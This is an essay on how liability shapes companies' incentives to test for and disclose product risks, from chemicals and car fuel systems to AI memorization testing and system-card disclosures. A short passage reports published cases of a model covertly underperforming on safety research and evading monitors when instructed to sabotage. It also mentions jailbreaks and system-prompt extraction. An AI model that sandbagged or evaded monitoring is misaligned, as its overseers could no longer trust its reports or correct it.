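*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) sets out the general theory and finds that strict liability leads a company to gather the right amount of information. According to the summary in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), the result under negligence, which makes only careless companies pay, depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts consider the decision not to test.

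The table assumes that injured customers can always prove their case. If they succeed only with probability q, not testing costs the company $2 million × q. That is more than $1.3 million only if q is above 65%. So even a company that is liable for all harm may skip the test if it expects customers to have trouble proving what hurt them.

A regulator could fine companies that don't test, but the less likely they are to be caught, the larger the fine has to be. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine would have to exceed $13 million to make this company test.

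The duty also has to specify what counts as a test. Suppose a $50,000 test finds only one defect in ten, and running it satisfies the law. A company liable only for known defects would expect to spend $130,000, while customers would still face $1.8 million of expected harm. Real rules have such gaps. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) points out that US bicycle makers have to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test for fire resistance but not for toxic smoke.

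Insurance can further weaken the incentive to test. In the example, a company that tests has an 80% chance of spending $500,000 and a 20% chance of spending $4.5 million. A company that doesn't test could buy full insurance for a fair premium of $2 million. The premium costs more on average, but a small company that couldn't survive a $4.5 million bill might prefer the certainty. Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that insurance can in this way give even free information a negative value for a cautious company.

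### Companies that choose not to know

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argued that US courts had put makers of toxic products in the position of a company that pays only for known defects. To have a case, someone who develops cancer decades after exposure to a chemical needs research showing that the chemical can cause that cancer. The manufacturer is usually best placed to do this research, and may be the only one that knows exactly what the product contains. But doing it may give the victim the missing evidence, without which the victim probably has no case.

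Wagner reported that no toxicity research existed for more than 80% of the chemicals in commerce. Government laboratories could not fill the gap. By 1987 they had tested 308 substances on animals for cancer, and each study took about six to eight years.

She faults companies only for leaving questions unanswered that a reasonable amount of research could answer. Some questions would take far more. For example, to show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one in a million animals, a laboratory would need about six million rodents, half of them as controls.

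Careful research doesn't reliably protect a company from liability either. Some courts excuse a company whose research was state of the art when it sold the product, but others don't, and the plaintiff often chooses the court. If a jury decides that the research fell slightly short of that standard, the company loses the defence and the plaintiff can still use the results as evidence against it.

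The 80% figure fits Wagner's argument but doesn't prove it, because research is expensive and companies might skip it even if nobody could sue them. The figure is also old, and in 2016 Congress made it easier for the Environmental Protection Agency to order tests. Still, Wagner identifies a weakness in Shavell's conclusion about strict liability. She says he mistakenly assumed that plaintiffs could get evidence from somewhere other than the manufacturer. In the worked example, this means he treated q as high, but for many chemicals it is close to zero.

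Her argument applies mainly to harms that appear long after exposure. If a ladder collapses, the injured person doesn't need the manufacturer's research to show what happened.

Wagner's follow-up, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2022), proposed that liability rules should require companies to disclose what they know and to rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown. The requirement to investigate is the duty to test in the table's last row.

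### Whether companies have to disclose the results

Forcing companies to publish their safety test results can lead them to test less, even though it seems likely to protect customers. Polinsky and Shavell show this with a model in which companies can pay to learn how dangerous their products are.

Here is a simple version with made-up profits. A product is equally likely to be low-risk or high-risk, and the company isn't liable for harm:

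| What customers see | Profit |
|---|---|
| A test showing low risk | $10 million |
| A test showing high risk | $4 million |
| No test result, where disclosure is mandatory | $6.5 million |
| No test result, where disclosure is voluntary | $6 million |

A company that reports no test result earns less under voluntary disclosure because customers suspect it is hiding something. But some companies haven't tested, so customers can't be sure, and a company with a bad result still earns more by keeping quiet than by disclosing it.

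If disclosure is mandatory, a company that tests earns either $10 million or $4 million, an average of $7 million. That is only $500,000 more than it earns without testing. If disclosure is voluntary, the company publishes a good result and hides a bad one, for an average of $8 million, which is $2 million more than it earns without testing. A test costing $1 million is therefore worth running only if the company can hide a bad result.

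Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Voluntary disclosure leads companies to run more tests and publish more good results, but some customers buy dangerous products whose makers know the risk. They reach the same conclusion for negligence. Under strict liability, the choice doesn't matter in their basic model, because customers expect full compensation and so don't care about the risk. That assumption is hard to accept when the harm is death. They also note that if customers can protect themselves, for example by taking a drug with food, a strictly liable company has a reason to publish even bad results.

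US chemical law has worked much like a rule that requires companies to disclose safety tests but not to run them. Makers of new chemicals have to send the government a notice with whatever safety results they have. According to Wagner, only about 17% of these notices contained any information on long-term safety. The rule plainly didn't produce much testing, but this figure doesn't show that it reduced testing, since nobody knows how much companies would have done without it.

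Like mandatory disclosure, discovery can force a company to reveal bad test results, in this case to the opponent in a lawsuit. But it applies only after someone sues, and protective orders often keep the results from customers. Discovery probably discourages testing less than a rule requiring companies to publish every result, except where a single lawsuit could cost more than the sales lost by publishing bad results.

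### Punishing companies for analysing risks

In 1994, six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died when the rear door of his mother's Dodge minivan opened in a crash and he was thrown out. A South Carolina jury ordered Chrysler, the van's maker, to pay $250 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate the victim. Chrysler had considered and rejected a stronger latch that would have cost 50 cents per vehicle plus $100,000 for tooling.

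The economist Viscusi (2015) argues in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that such verdicts punish companies for thinking about safety. Jurors compare the 50 cents it would have cost to change one van with the death of a child, whereas the company had to compare the cost of changing every van with the small chance of a death in any one of them.

Viscusi is right about the proper comparison, but that comparison may not help Chrysler. Fitting the latch to a million vans would have cost about $600,000. At the time of his article, US transport regulators were willing to spend $9.1 million to prevent one expected death, or roughly $5.8 million in 1994 dollars. By that standard, the latch was worth fitting if it prevented about one death per 10 million vans.

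Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, surveyed almost 500 people eligible for jury service to find out whether risk analysis itself counts against a company. Each considered a car accident case, and the cases differed in whether and how the company had analysed the risk. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when the company had weighed cost against safety. They punished the company more harshly even when its analysis followed the methods of government regulators.

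Surprisingly, companies that placed a higher value on a life faced larger awards. Viscusi thinks jurors used the company's figure as an anchor, or starting point. Suppose one company values each life at $1 million and another at $5 million. A juror who wants to make either company regret its decision may pick an award somewhat above that company's figure, so the company that valued lives more highly would then pay more.

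In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, MacCoun replied that harsher punishment for companies that analyse risks should surprise nobody after the public outrage over the Ford Pinto. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert had already criticized an earlier study in which Viscusi and Reid Hastie argued that hindsight makes jurors bad at setting punitive damages.

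Survey participants don't sit through a trial, hear a defence lawyer explain the analysis, or deliberate, although it isn't clear that deliberation would help companies. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book of about 20 such experiments, in which awards became larger and less consistent when jurors decided together.

A more important limit is that the companies in the experiment analysed a risk and then left the product as it was. A juror could reasonably think that knowingly leaving a danger in place is worse than overlooking it. The experiment is therefore evidence that testing may hurt a company that doesn't repair the product, but not that it would hurt one that does. In the worked example, the company that finds a defect repairs it, because $4 million is less than $10 million.

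Judges also moderate jury decisions. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* (Viscusi, 2001) found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jury-eligible participants. In real cases, judges often reduce or overturn the largest awards. A company that settles early or worries about its reputation may still react to the first news reports.

### The Ford Pinto

In 1972, a car rear-ended a Ford Pinto on a California freeway, and the Pinto caught fire. The driver died, and 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw suffered serious burns. The jury in *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge reduced to $3.5 million.

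In the popular account, Ford calculated that compensating burned customers would be cheaper than spending $11 per Pinto on a safer fuel system. A Ford document does contain such a calculation, which put the cost of a design change at $137.5 million and the benefits at $49.6 million, valuing each burn death at $200,000.

The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). Ford had prepared the document in response to a proposed federal regulation, and it was about fires after rollovers, not rear impacts. The calculation covered cars and light trucks across the whole industry. At $11 per vehicle, $137.5 million would pay for 12.5 million vehicles, but Ford built only about three million Pintos. The $200,000 figure came from the federal safety regulator.

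The correction doesn't clear Ford. According to the appeals court's 1981 opinion in *Grimshaw*, Ford crash-tested Pinto prototypes before it sold the car, and their fuel tanks leaked after rear impacts at about 20 miles an hour. Ford could have reduced the danger cheaply but didn't. These tests were much better evidence of what Ford knew than the famous calculation, which was about a different kind of accident.

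If Ford hadn't run its own tests, it could have more easily disputed that it knew the Pinto was dangerous. But this would have helped little in disputing the danger itself, because the plaintiffs could have crash-tested a Pinto themselves.

In a similar document from 1973, the General Motors (GM) engineer Edward Ivey also valued each death at $200,000 and estimated that preventing all fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, though the judge later cut this to about $1.1 billion. The plaintiffs said GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank, for $8.59 per car.

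Viscusi defends making such calculations but says GM's value for a life was far too low. The regulators' $9.1 million is about $1.7 million in 1973 dollars. At that value, Ivey's $2.20 becomes about $19, and moving the tank would have been worthwhile if it prevented 45% of the deaths. A better analysis might have led GM to move the tank, leaving the company with less to defend in court.

### Tobacco research

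Cigarette companies studied the dangers of smoking for decades while denying them in public. To keep the results out of court, they gave lawyers a large role in the research. Lawyers helped choose scientific projects for an industry-funded research council. At the American company Brown & Williamson, they also controlled how staff received reports from its British parent's laboratories. In 1985, one of the company's lawyers proposed labelling some scientific files "deadwood" and shipping them out of the country.

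In at least one case, fear of lawsuits seems to have ended research. In 1984, Philip Morris closed a laboratory where Victor DeNoble had studied how nicotine affects rats. He told Congress ten years later that the company had worried his results would hurt it in litigation. This is a former employee's account of the company's motive, but the closure did come after he and a colleague had found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine.

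The secrecy lasted until the 1990s. In 1994, thousands of pages of Brown & Williamson's documents reached newspapers, members of Congress and a professor in California. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry then forced the companies to produce millions more pages. Minnesota courts ordered them to hand over many documents they had called privileged, partly under the rule that privilege doesn't protect communications made to further a crime or fraud.

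The history of tobacco litigation shows that companies can use lawyers to keep research secret for a long time. That matters more to managers than whether it stays secret forever, because an executive who hid a report in 1965 had probably retired before any jury saw it. Liability also doesn't always stop companies from learning about a danger. Cigarette makers wanted to understand nicotine because they sold it, so they often kept doing research and focused on controlling who could read it.

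### General Motors' ignition switch

In some GM cars, the ignition switch could slip from "run" to "off" while someone was driving. The engine then lost power, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash. In 2005, a GM manager estimated that a better switch would cost 90 cents per car plus $400,000 for machinery. Fitting it in all 619,122 cars in GM's first recall would have cost less than $1 million.

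GM did not recall the cars with the defective switch until 2014. By then it had linked 13 deaths to the switch, and by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, testified that in 2007 the company estimated a recall would cost $100 million. Viscusi calculates that, by the regulators' standard, preventing 13 deaths would have been worth $118 million and preventing 50 would have been worth $455 million.

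GM's staff knew about the problem with the switch, so it is a poor example of chosen ignorance. But they described the problem in ways that made it seem less serious. A confidential memo told employees to write only "engineering results, facts, and judgments" and listed words to avoid, including "deathtrap" and "you're toast", but also "defect", "safety", "problem" and "serious". Another memo gave examples of unhelpful comments by people who drove company cars, such as "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen".

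Some of this advice is reasonable. "The engine stopped at 60 miles an hour" is more useful to an engineer than "deathtrap". But an employee who can't write "safety" will have trouble explaining why the company should act quickly. GM officials classified the faulty switch as a matter of "convenience". The law also requires a carmaker to notify the government within five days of determining that a defect is related to safety, and a company that never uses the word may take much longer to reach that conclusion.

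Viscusi suggests that GM avoided frank discussion because juries had punished carmakers for their risk analyses. A 315-page investigation that GM commissioned mentions no economic study of the switch's safety, although the company had made such studies in the 1970s. Viscusi admits, however, that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits caused the change. It may also have had other causes. GM's managers wanted to build cheap cars, and Barra described the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agreed on a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

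The guidance didn't protect GM. The government attached the list of forbidden words to its public 2014 settlement with the company. The fine was $35 million, the maximum the law allowed. That was about a third of what GM had expected a recall to cost, so a company could save money by keeping quiet if a fine were the only penalty.

### Investigations of data breaches

The most direct evidence that fear of litigation changes investigations comes from cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed dozens of people who handle data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and the technical investigators companies hire after an attack.

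Researchers found that after a cyberattack, lawyers often take charge of the investigation so that the company can claim privilege over it. Lawyers may tell investigators to leave recommendations out of their reports, or not to write a report at all. They may also restrict which employees can see the findings. This can leave the people repairing the network without a written account of how the attacker got in.

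Court decisions help explain these precautions. After a 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over its investigators' report. The bank already had a contract with the investigators' firm for similar work, and had shared the report with dozens of employees and several regulators. The court thought the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. A lawyer who reads that decision will advise the next client to hire a different firm and share the report with fewer people, which makes the report easier to protect from disclosure but less useful.

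The interviewees were describing their own work, and some may have exaggerated or generalized from a few bad cases. The study also doesn't measure whether companies that avoid written reports suffer more attacks later. But the interviews show how the harm happens, which the GM record leaves uncertain. The lawyers gave these instructions explicitly because of litigation.

In most of these cases the company still investigated, because it has to stop an attack whether or not anyone sues. But the written record was worse, and fewer people could learn from it. AI companies are in a similar position with failures that embarrass them or drive away customers. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to stop them from looking for those failures, but it could easily affect what they write down.

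### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI companies most resemble carmakers in knowing more about their products than the people who sue them. OpenAI's engineers could find out much more easily than the Times could which articles its models reproduced, just as Ford's engineers knew about their crash tests before Grimshaw's lawyers did. Discovery also works the same way for a chatbot as for a car, and AI companies face the same choice as carmakers about whether to use privilege to protect their tests from disclosure.

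But outsiders can test a chatbot, so its developer gains less from ignorance. Nobody outside a chemical company could easily find out whether its product caused cancer after 20 years, but a stranger with a test account got sexual messages from Character.AI in less than an hour. In the worked example, a company that is liable for all harm will test its product once its customers have more than a 65% chance of proving their case. An injured user who still has the conversation may well have a better chance than that, at least of proving what the chatbot said. A user who became gradually more isolated over two years of conversations is much closer to Wagner's cancer patient, because she would need research on many users to show that the chatbot was the cause.

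Variable outputs give developers another way to avoid learning about failures. Two identical cars hit at the same speed will usually leak in much the same way, but a chatbot may give a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A developer that stops after 1,000 tries will probably see no failures and could report a perfect score, although a million such conversations a day would produce about 100 dangerous answers. The developer would need about 30,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. This is the same problem as with the $50,000 test, and a duty to test would leave the developer free to choose the number of tries unless the duty specified it.

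It's also harder to say what an AI developer knew. Ford either had or hadn't seen its fuel tanks leak, but every AI company knows that its models sometimes give dangerous answers. A plaintiff therefore has to show that the company knew about a particular kind of failure and roughly how often it happened.

AI companies have more incentive to test when a defect is easy to repair. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user at once, while GM had to bring in hundreds of thousands of cars. If a repair costs $500,000 instead of $4 million, the company in the worked example expects to spend $600,000 if it tests and $2 million if it doesn't. But developers replace their models within months, so a defect has less time to cause harm, which weakens the incentive. If the expected harm from a defect falls from $10 million to $1 million, the company expects to lose only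 $200,000 by skipping the test, and it won't pay $500,000 to test each version.

Testing becomes worthwhile again if the same defect would carry over into later models. If it would cause $1 million of harm in each of ten versions, one early test would prevent the original $10 million, provided the company kept the results and the next model's engineers could read them. Following advice to write less down would especially hurt such a company, because each new team would have to find the defect again.

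Models that anyone can download are more like cars. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make people delete the old one, so a defect it misses before release may keep causing harm for years.

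## Which evaluations AI companies run, publish and leave out

If the threat of lawsuits changes what AI companies test or publish, the change should appear in the reports they release with their models. Copying is a good subject to check because some companies measured it before anyone sued them over a language model.

### Copying in model reports

In the memorization section of OpenAI's 2019 paper on GPT-2, the researchers counted runs of eight words that the model's output shared with its training data. They also found that GPT-2 could reproduce the Gettysburg Address, which appeared about 40 times in that data, when given the first sentence and a half. In 2022, Google ran the standard 50-token extraction test on its model PaLM and reported that the largest version reproduced 2.4% of the sampled passages exactly.

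Companies continued this practice after they were sued. Authors sued Meta in July 2023, and a year later Meta published memorization rates for Llama 3. Google was also a defendant when it published its 2024 report on Gemini. Ahmed and colleagues cite both reports as examples of the standard test.

| Company | Earlier report | Later report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 (2019): overlap with training data | o1 (2024): refusals "near or at 100%", no number of prompts |
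| Google | PaLM (2022): 2.4% of sampled passages | Gemini 2.5 (2025): lower memorization rates than earlier models |
| Meta | Llama 3 (2024): about 1% for the largest model | Llama 4 (2025): no memorization rate |
| Anthropic | Claude 2 (2023): no memorization rate | Claude 4 (2025): no memorization rate |
| xAI | Grok-1 (2023): no memorization rate | Grok 3 (2025): no published risk tests that outside scorers would credit |

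AI companies did not clearly change what they published about memorization when the lawsuits began. Anthropic published no memorization rate for Claude 2, which came out before the music publishers sued, so the lawsuit isn't needed to explain why it published none later. Meta better fits the expected pattern of publishing less after being sued, but it published memorization figures for Llama 3 a year into its lawsuit. It left them out for Llama 4, but it released that model with a model card instead of a long technical report, which meant leaving out many details unrelated to copying as well.

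OpenAI changed what it measured. In the system card for its o1 models, OpenAI (2024) reported on "regurgitation evaluations", which test whether a model refuses requests to reproduce training data, not how much it has memorized. The models scored "near or at 100%". That could describe a score of 99%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million requests for copyrighted text, or 99.99%, which would mean 100.

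OpenAI gave more precise results elsewhere in the same card. It checked the reasoning behind 102,443 answers for signs of deception and reported that its monitor had flagged 811. It also printed near-perfect scores of 0.995 and 0.99 for an easy test of whether its models refuse to produce harmful content. The missing regurgitation figures therefore can't be explained by a general habit of vagueness or a view that near-perfect scores aren't worth printing. When the card was published, OpenAI had been defending itself against the Times's lawsuit for nine months, and the newspaper would have been interested in an exact failure rate.

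OpenAI's 2026 system cards give copying little prominence. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with the seven most important things to know about the launch, which include cyberattacks, jailbreaks, monitoring and safety for teenagers, but not copying. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has headings for mental health, jailbreaks and prompt injection in its safety and robustness sections, but none for regurgitation.

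OpenAI may have an innocent reason for no longer publishing its regurgitation test. It says in the Astra card that it retired two older tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, because recent models do so well on them. The regurgitation test, with scores near 100% in 2024, would be an obvious candidate to retire for the same reason. But OpenAI may still be running the test without publishing it, and it needs some such test to keep its filter up to date.

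#### What an average leaves out

Even when companies publish memorization rates, authors learn very little from them about their own books. Google reported low rates for Gemini 2.5, but Ahmed and colleagues extracted most of a Harry Potter book from the same model without a jailbreak. Both results can be right, because the rate is an average over a random sample of the training data and can be low even if the model memorized a particular book.

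Suppose a company trains on 10 trillion tokens and tests 10,000 random passages of 100 tokens each. The first Harry Potter book is about 100,000 tokens long, or 1,000 such passages. If the training data contained one copy, the expected number of Harry Potter passages in the sample would be:

10,000 × 1,000 / 100,000,000,000 = 0.0001

The test would probably miss the book even if the model had memorized every word. Even with 100 copies in the data, the sample would have about a 1% chance of including a passage from it.

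Averages are also safer to publish because they don't identify potential plaintiffs, whereas a list of 100 memorized novels would identify up to 100. Such a list would also be awkward for companies that, according to Liu and colleagues, have repeatedly assured courts and regulators that their models don't store copies of training data. Fear of lawsuits may therefore explain why Google and Meta published their results as averages better than it explains whether they published any results.

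### Evidence about motives

Meta's record contains unusually direct evidence, though about training data rather than tests. In February 2023, the first Llama paper listed Books3, the collection of pirated books, as one of Meta's sources. Authors relied on that disclosure when they sued Meta on July 7. On July 18, Meta released Llama 2 with a paper that described the data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta can't have written the paper in 11 days, but it could have removed a paragraph in that time. It could also have been reacting to an earlier suit, which other authors filed against OpenAI in June.

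In internal messages that became public in the same lawsuit, Meta employees discussed training on Library Genesis and proposed not disclosing it. One worry was that press coverage of a pirated dataset would weaken Meta's position with regulators. Another message described training the model to refuse requests that posed a copyright risk, such as requests for the opening pages of a Harry Potter book or the titles of the e-books it had been trained on. These messages are good evidence that legal and political risk affected what Meta disclosed about its data, but weaker evidence that it affected what Meta disclosed about its tests, because Meta later published the Llama 3 memorization rates.

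OpenAI attributed its secrecy to competition instead. When it released GPT-4 in March 2023, before any author or newspaper had sued it over ChatGPT, it withheld nearly everything about the training data. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that training data was technology, and that OpenAI kept it secret for much the same reason as the number of parameters. He didn't reply when the reporter asked whether the data included pirated material, which leaves open whether OpenAI had another motive too.

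xAI also cites trade secrets. It challenged a California law, AB 2013, that makes developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that disclosure would destroy the value of its methods. A federal district court upheld the law's core requirements and the case continued, according to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. The argument may well be sincere, but a company can't get a disclosure law struck down by saying that it would help people sue. xAI had to choose a legal ground whatever its real motive was.

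#### The transparency index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Much of the fall may come from changes to the index rather than from companies disclosing less for fear of lawsuits. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new, and the researchers made others stricter. They also added companies, and only seven developers submitted reports, down from 14.

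The index is more useful for comparing subjects within one year. Wan and colleagues think copyright suits discourage companies from disclosing their training data, and that companies hide their computing power because they see it as a competitive advantage. A figure for computing power would tell a copyright plaintiff nothing about which books a company used. If fear of copyright suits were the main reason for secrecy, companies should be much more open about computing than about data. They aren't:

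| Subject | Average score |
|---|---|
| How the company acquired its data | 31% |
| Size and make-up of the data | 15% |
| Computing power | 26% |

The comparison is rough because some questions are harder to satisfy than others. But it suggests that trade secrecy could explain much of why companies disclose so little about data, even if there were no lawsuits.

Differences between companies support the same conclusion. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all copyright defendants, but their scores fell by different amounts from 2024 to 2025 (14, 5, 6 and 29 points respectively). IBM scored 95 overall and answered every question about how it built its model. Wan and colleagues conclude that individual companies' choices matter a great deal.

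In its answers for Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI disclosed more about risk and safeguards than about how it built its o3 model. It earned one of the 34 points for how it built the model, by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. It answered most of the other questions about data with "Not disclosed". It earned three of the five points for disclosures about risk and four of the five for safeguards.

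None of the 100 questions in the 2025 index covers memorization of copyrighted work, so a company could publish thorough tests of copying without earning a point for them.

A related question is whether companies disclose train-test overlap, which occurs when benchmark questions also appear in the training data. A model that has memorized the answers gets an inflated score. None of the 13 companies disclosed this overlap adequately. Disclosing it would help copyright owners little, so embarrassment over inflated scores is a more likely reason for the omission than fear of a lawsuit. Some companies have since said more. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic disclosed more about this problem than OpenAI and Google did in the cards it reviewed.

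#### Cost and loss of interest

Cost is a poor reason not to test famous books. Ahmed and colleagues spent $2.44 on the long extraction run that recovered most of the first Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about $120 on the run that recovered a nearly complete copy from Claude. At those prices, testing 1,000 books would cost between $2,440 and $120,000, not including any jailbreaking. A developer would pay less because it doesn't pay retail prices for its own model and can compute the probability of each passage directly.

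Loss of interest in testing for copying is harder to rule out. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that developers of leading models rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks, a category much broader than copying. A safety team with a few weeks before a release may reasonably spend them testing whether the model can assist cyberattacks rather than testing for copying, because a cyberattack can do more harm, such as shutting down a hospital.

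### Why companies publish other failures

OpenAI publishes some failures that look much worse than copying. It has described its agents misbehaving, and in November 2026 it reported that a model had covertly underperformed on safety research. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI says the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, is less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when testers instruct it to sabotage a task. OpenAI also disclosed that it paused some training for two weeks after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

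Unlike evidence that a model memorized a novel, these admissions rarely reveal someone with a legal claim. Nobody can sue just because a model has become harder to monitor. If an agent later causes damage, the victim could cite the card as proof that OpenAI knew of the danger, but there may never be such a lawsuit. The copyright owner of a memorized novel can already ask for statutory damages without proving lost sales.

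The security incident may also have been impossible to keep secret, because it involved another company, which could have described it first. Outsiders can also extract books from a model, but they can't produce a developer's complete list.

OpenAI can also benefit from publishing safety failures. Researchers can help solve a monitoring problem they know about, and a company that admits a weakness may look more trustworthy to customers and regulators. Publishing a list of memorized books would bring few of these benefits.

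The problem with this explanation is that OpenAI also publishes tests on the subjects of the personal injury suits against it, where many people have claims. The Astra card covers long conversations in which signs of self-harm emerge gradually, and it has a separate set of tests for users under 18. The GPT-5.5 Instant card includes mental health tests with simulated users who behave adversarially. These tests resemble the ones Adam Raine's parents say OpenAI should have run on GPT-4o.

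Differences in the law may explain this. Looking for a danger and reducing it helps a company defend a negligence case, whereas a list of memorized works gives a copyright plaintiff much of the evidence they need. The lawsuits may therefore encourage companies to test for self-harm but discourage them from publishing tests for copying. The cards can't prove that the lawsuits had this effect, because parents, reporters and regulators were also demanding better protection for teenagers then.

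OpenAI also qualifies its results in a way that limits their value to plaintiffs. In the Astra card, it warns that its error rates don't represent average use, because it built the tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it adds a similar warning to the results for teenagers. The warnings are correct, and OpenAI's lawyers can also cite them against anyone who treats the failure rates as typical.

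Companies in similar legal positions still publish different evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) counted more than ten tests related to chemical and biological weapons, over 16 pages, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4. It found none for R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi complains that OpenAI's system cards lack many things that Anthropic's contain. OpenAI and Anthropic both face copyright suits, so the difference probably reflects their priorities more than legal advice.

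### Rules that require disclosure

Several laws now require AI companies to publish safety information even if it might be used against them. Most of these rules cover catastrophic risks and would not require a company to disclose which novels its model can reproduce.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the danger of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, so a chatbot contributing to one teenager's suicide would not qualify.

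SB 53 may partly explain why OpenAI is open about monitoring. Under the law, critical incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But developers report these incidents to the state, not the public, and OpenAI was publishing tests of dangerous capabilities well before the law existed.

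New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with an agreement to amend it, and it was due to take effect on January 1, 2027. That month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply unless a court blocks the law or Congress overrides it.

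California's AB 2013 is more relevant to copyright because it requires developers to summarize their training datasets and state whether these include copyrighted material. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all published summaries by the deadline, though AlgeriaTech notes that they vary in depth. A novelist learns little from a statement that the data includes some copyrighted works, since almost everything on the web is under copyright.

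The European Union comes closest to requiring tests for copying. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. Under its copyright chapter, they agree to respect websites' opt-outs when collecting data, handle complaints from copyright owners, and take proportionate technical measures to stop models from unlawfully reproducing protected training content.

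A company can hardly know whether such measures work without testing them. But the chapter doesn't specify a test or pass mark or require companies to publish results, so a developer could satisfy it with an internal evaluation that it keeps private. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

If every developer had to run the same copying test and publish the result, one motive for secrecy would weaken, because a company would no longer stand out by admitting that its model memorizes books. Companies would still face legal risk because plaintiffs would have the results, and legislators would have to decide whether courts could use them as evidence.

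### Legal risks for outside testers

When companies leave a test out, outsiders can often run it, but doing so may break the company's rules. OpenAI's consumer terms forbid automated extraction of output and attempts to get around its safeguards, and a large extraction experiment may involve both. The company can easily close the tester's account, which may end the study. It can also sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show that the breach caused it some loss.

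US computer-misuse law is more frightening because it carries criminal penalties. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who is allowed to see certain information doesn't break this law by using it for a forbidden purpose. A researcher who asks ChatGPT for a chapter of a novel through an ordinary account therefore has a good defence. That defence is weaker if the researcher borrows another person's login, or opens a new account after the company has banned the old one.

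In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes a medical chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence alleged that a Pathway executive used false credentials to access the chatbot and adversarial prompts to extract its system prompt. It brought claims under computer-misuse, trade secret and contract law, and under the rule against circumventing technical protection of copyrighted works.

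The allegations describe a competitor seeking a trade secret, which differs a good deal from testing a model for memorized books. But the circumvention claim could worry researchers, because a jailbreak also gets around a technical barrier. The law defines circumvention as doing this without the copyright owner's authority. If the Times jailbreaks a chatbot to extract its own article, it can argue that, as the owner, it gave itself permission, but a university researcher who extracts a novel can't. The developer would have an awkward case too, because arguing that its refusals protect a copyrighted book would come close to admitting that the model contains the book.

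Researchers asked for an exemption from the circumvention rule to study bias and other harmful outputs of AI systems. The Librarian of Congress denied it in October 2024, after the Copyright Office concluded that the researchers' problems came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. That conclusion gives researchers some reassurance about the circumvention rule, but companies can still ban them from their platforms. Since 2022, the Justice Department has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research, but it doesn't prevent companies from suing, and it isn't clear that a copyright test counts as security research.

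A safe harbour would reduce these risks. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, who also worked on the transparency index, and other researchers proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. The 2025 index asks developers to disclose their policy on legal action against such researchers. xAI earned no points for this question or for any of the other six questions on monitoring after release.

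Even a generous safe harbour may not suit plaintiffs. Its rules would probably require testers to warn the company before going public, which would give the company time to block the output. A plaintiff's lawyer could save complete records first, but once the company had blocked the output, the other side could not repeat the test on the public product.

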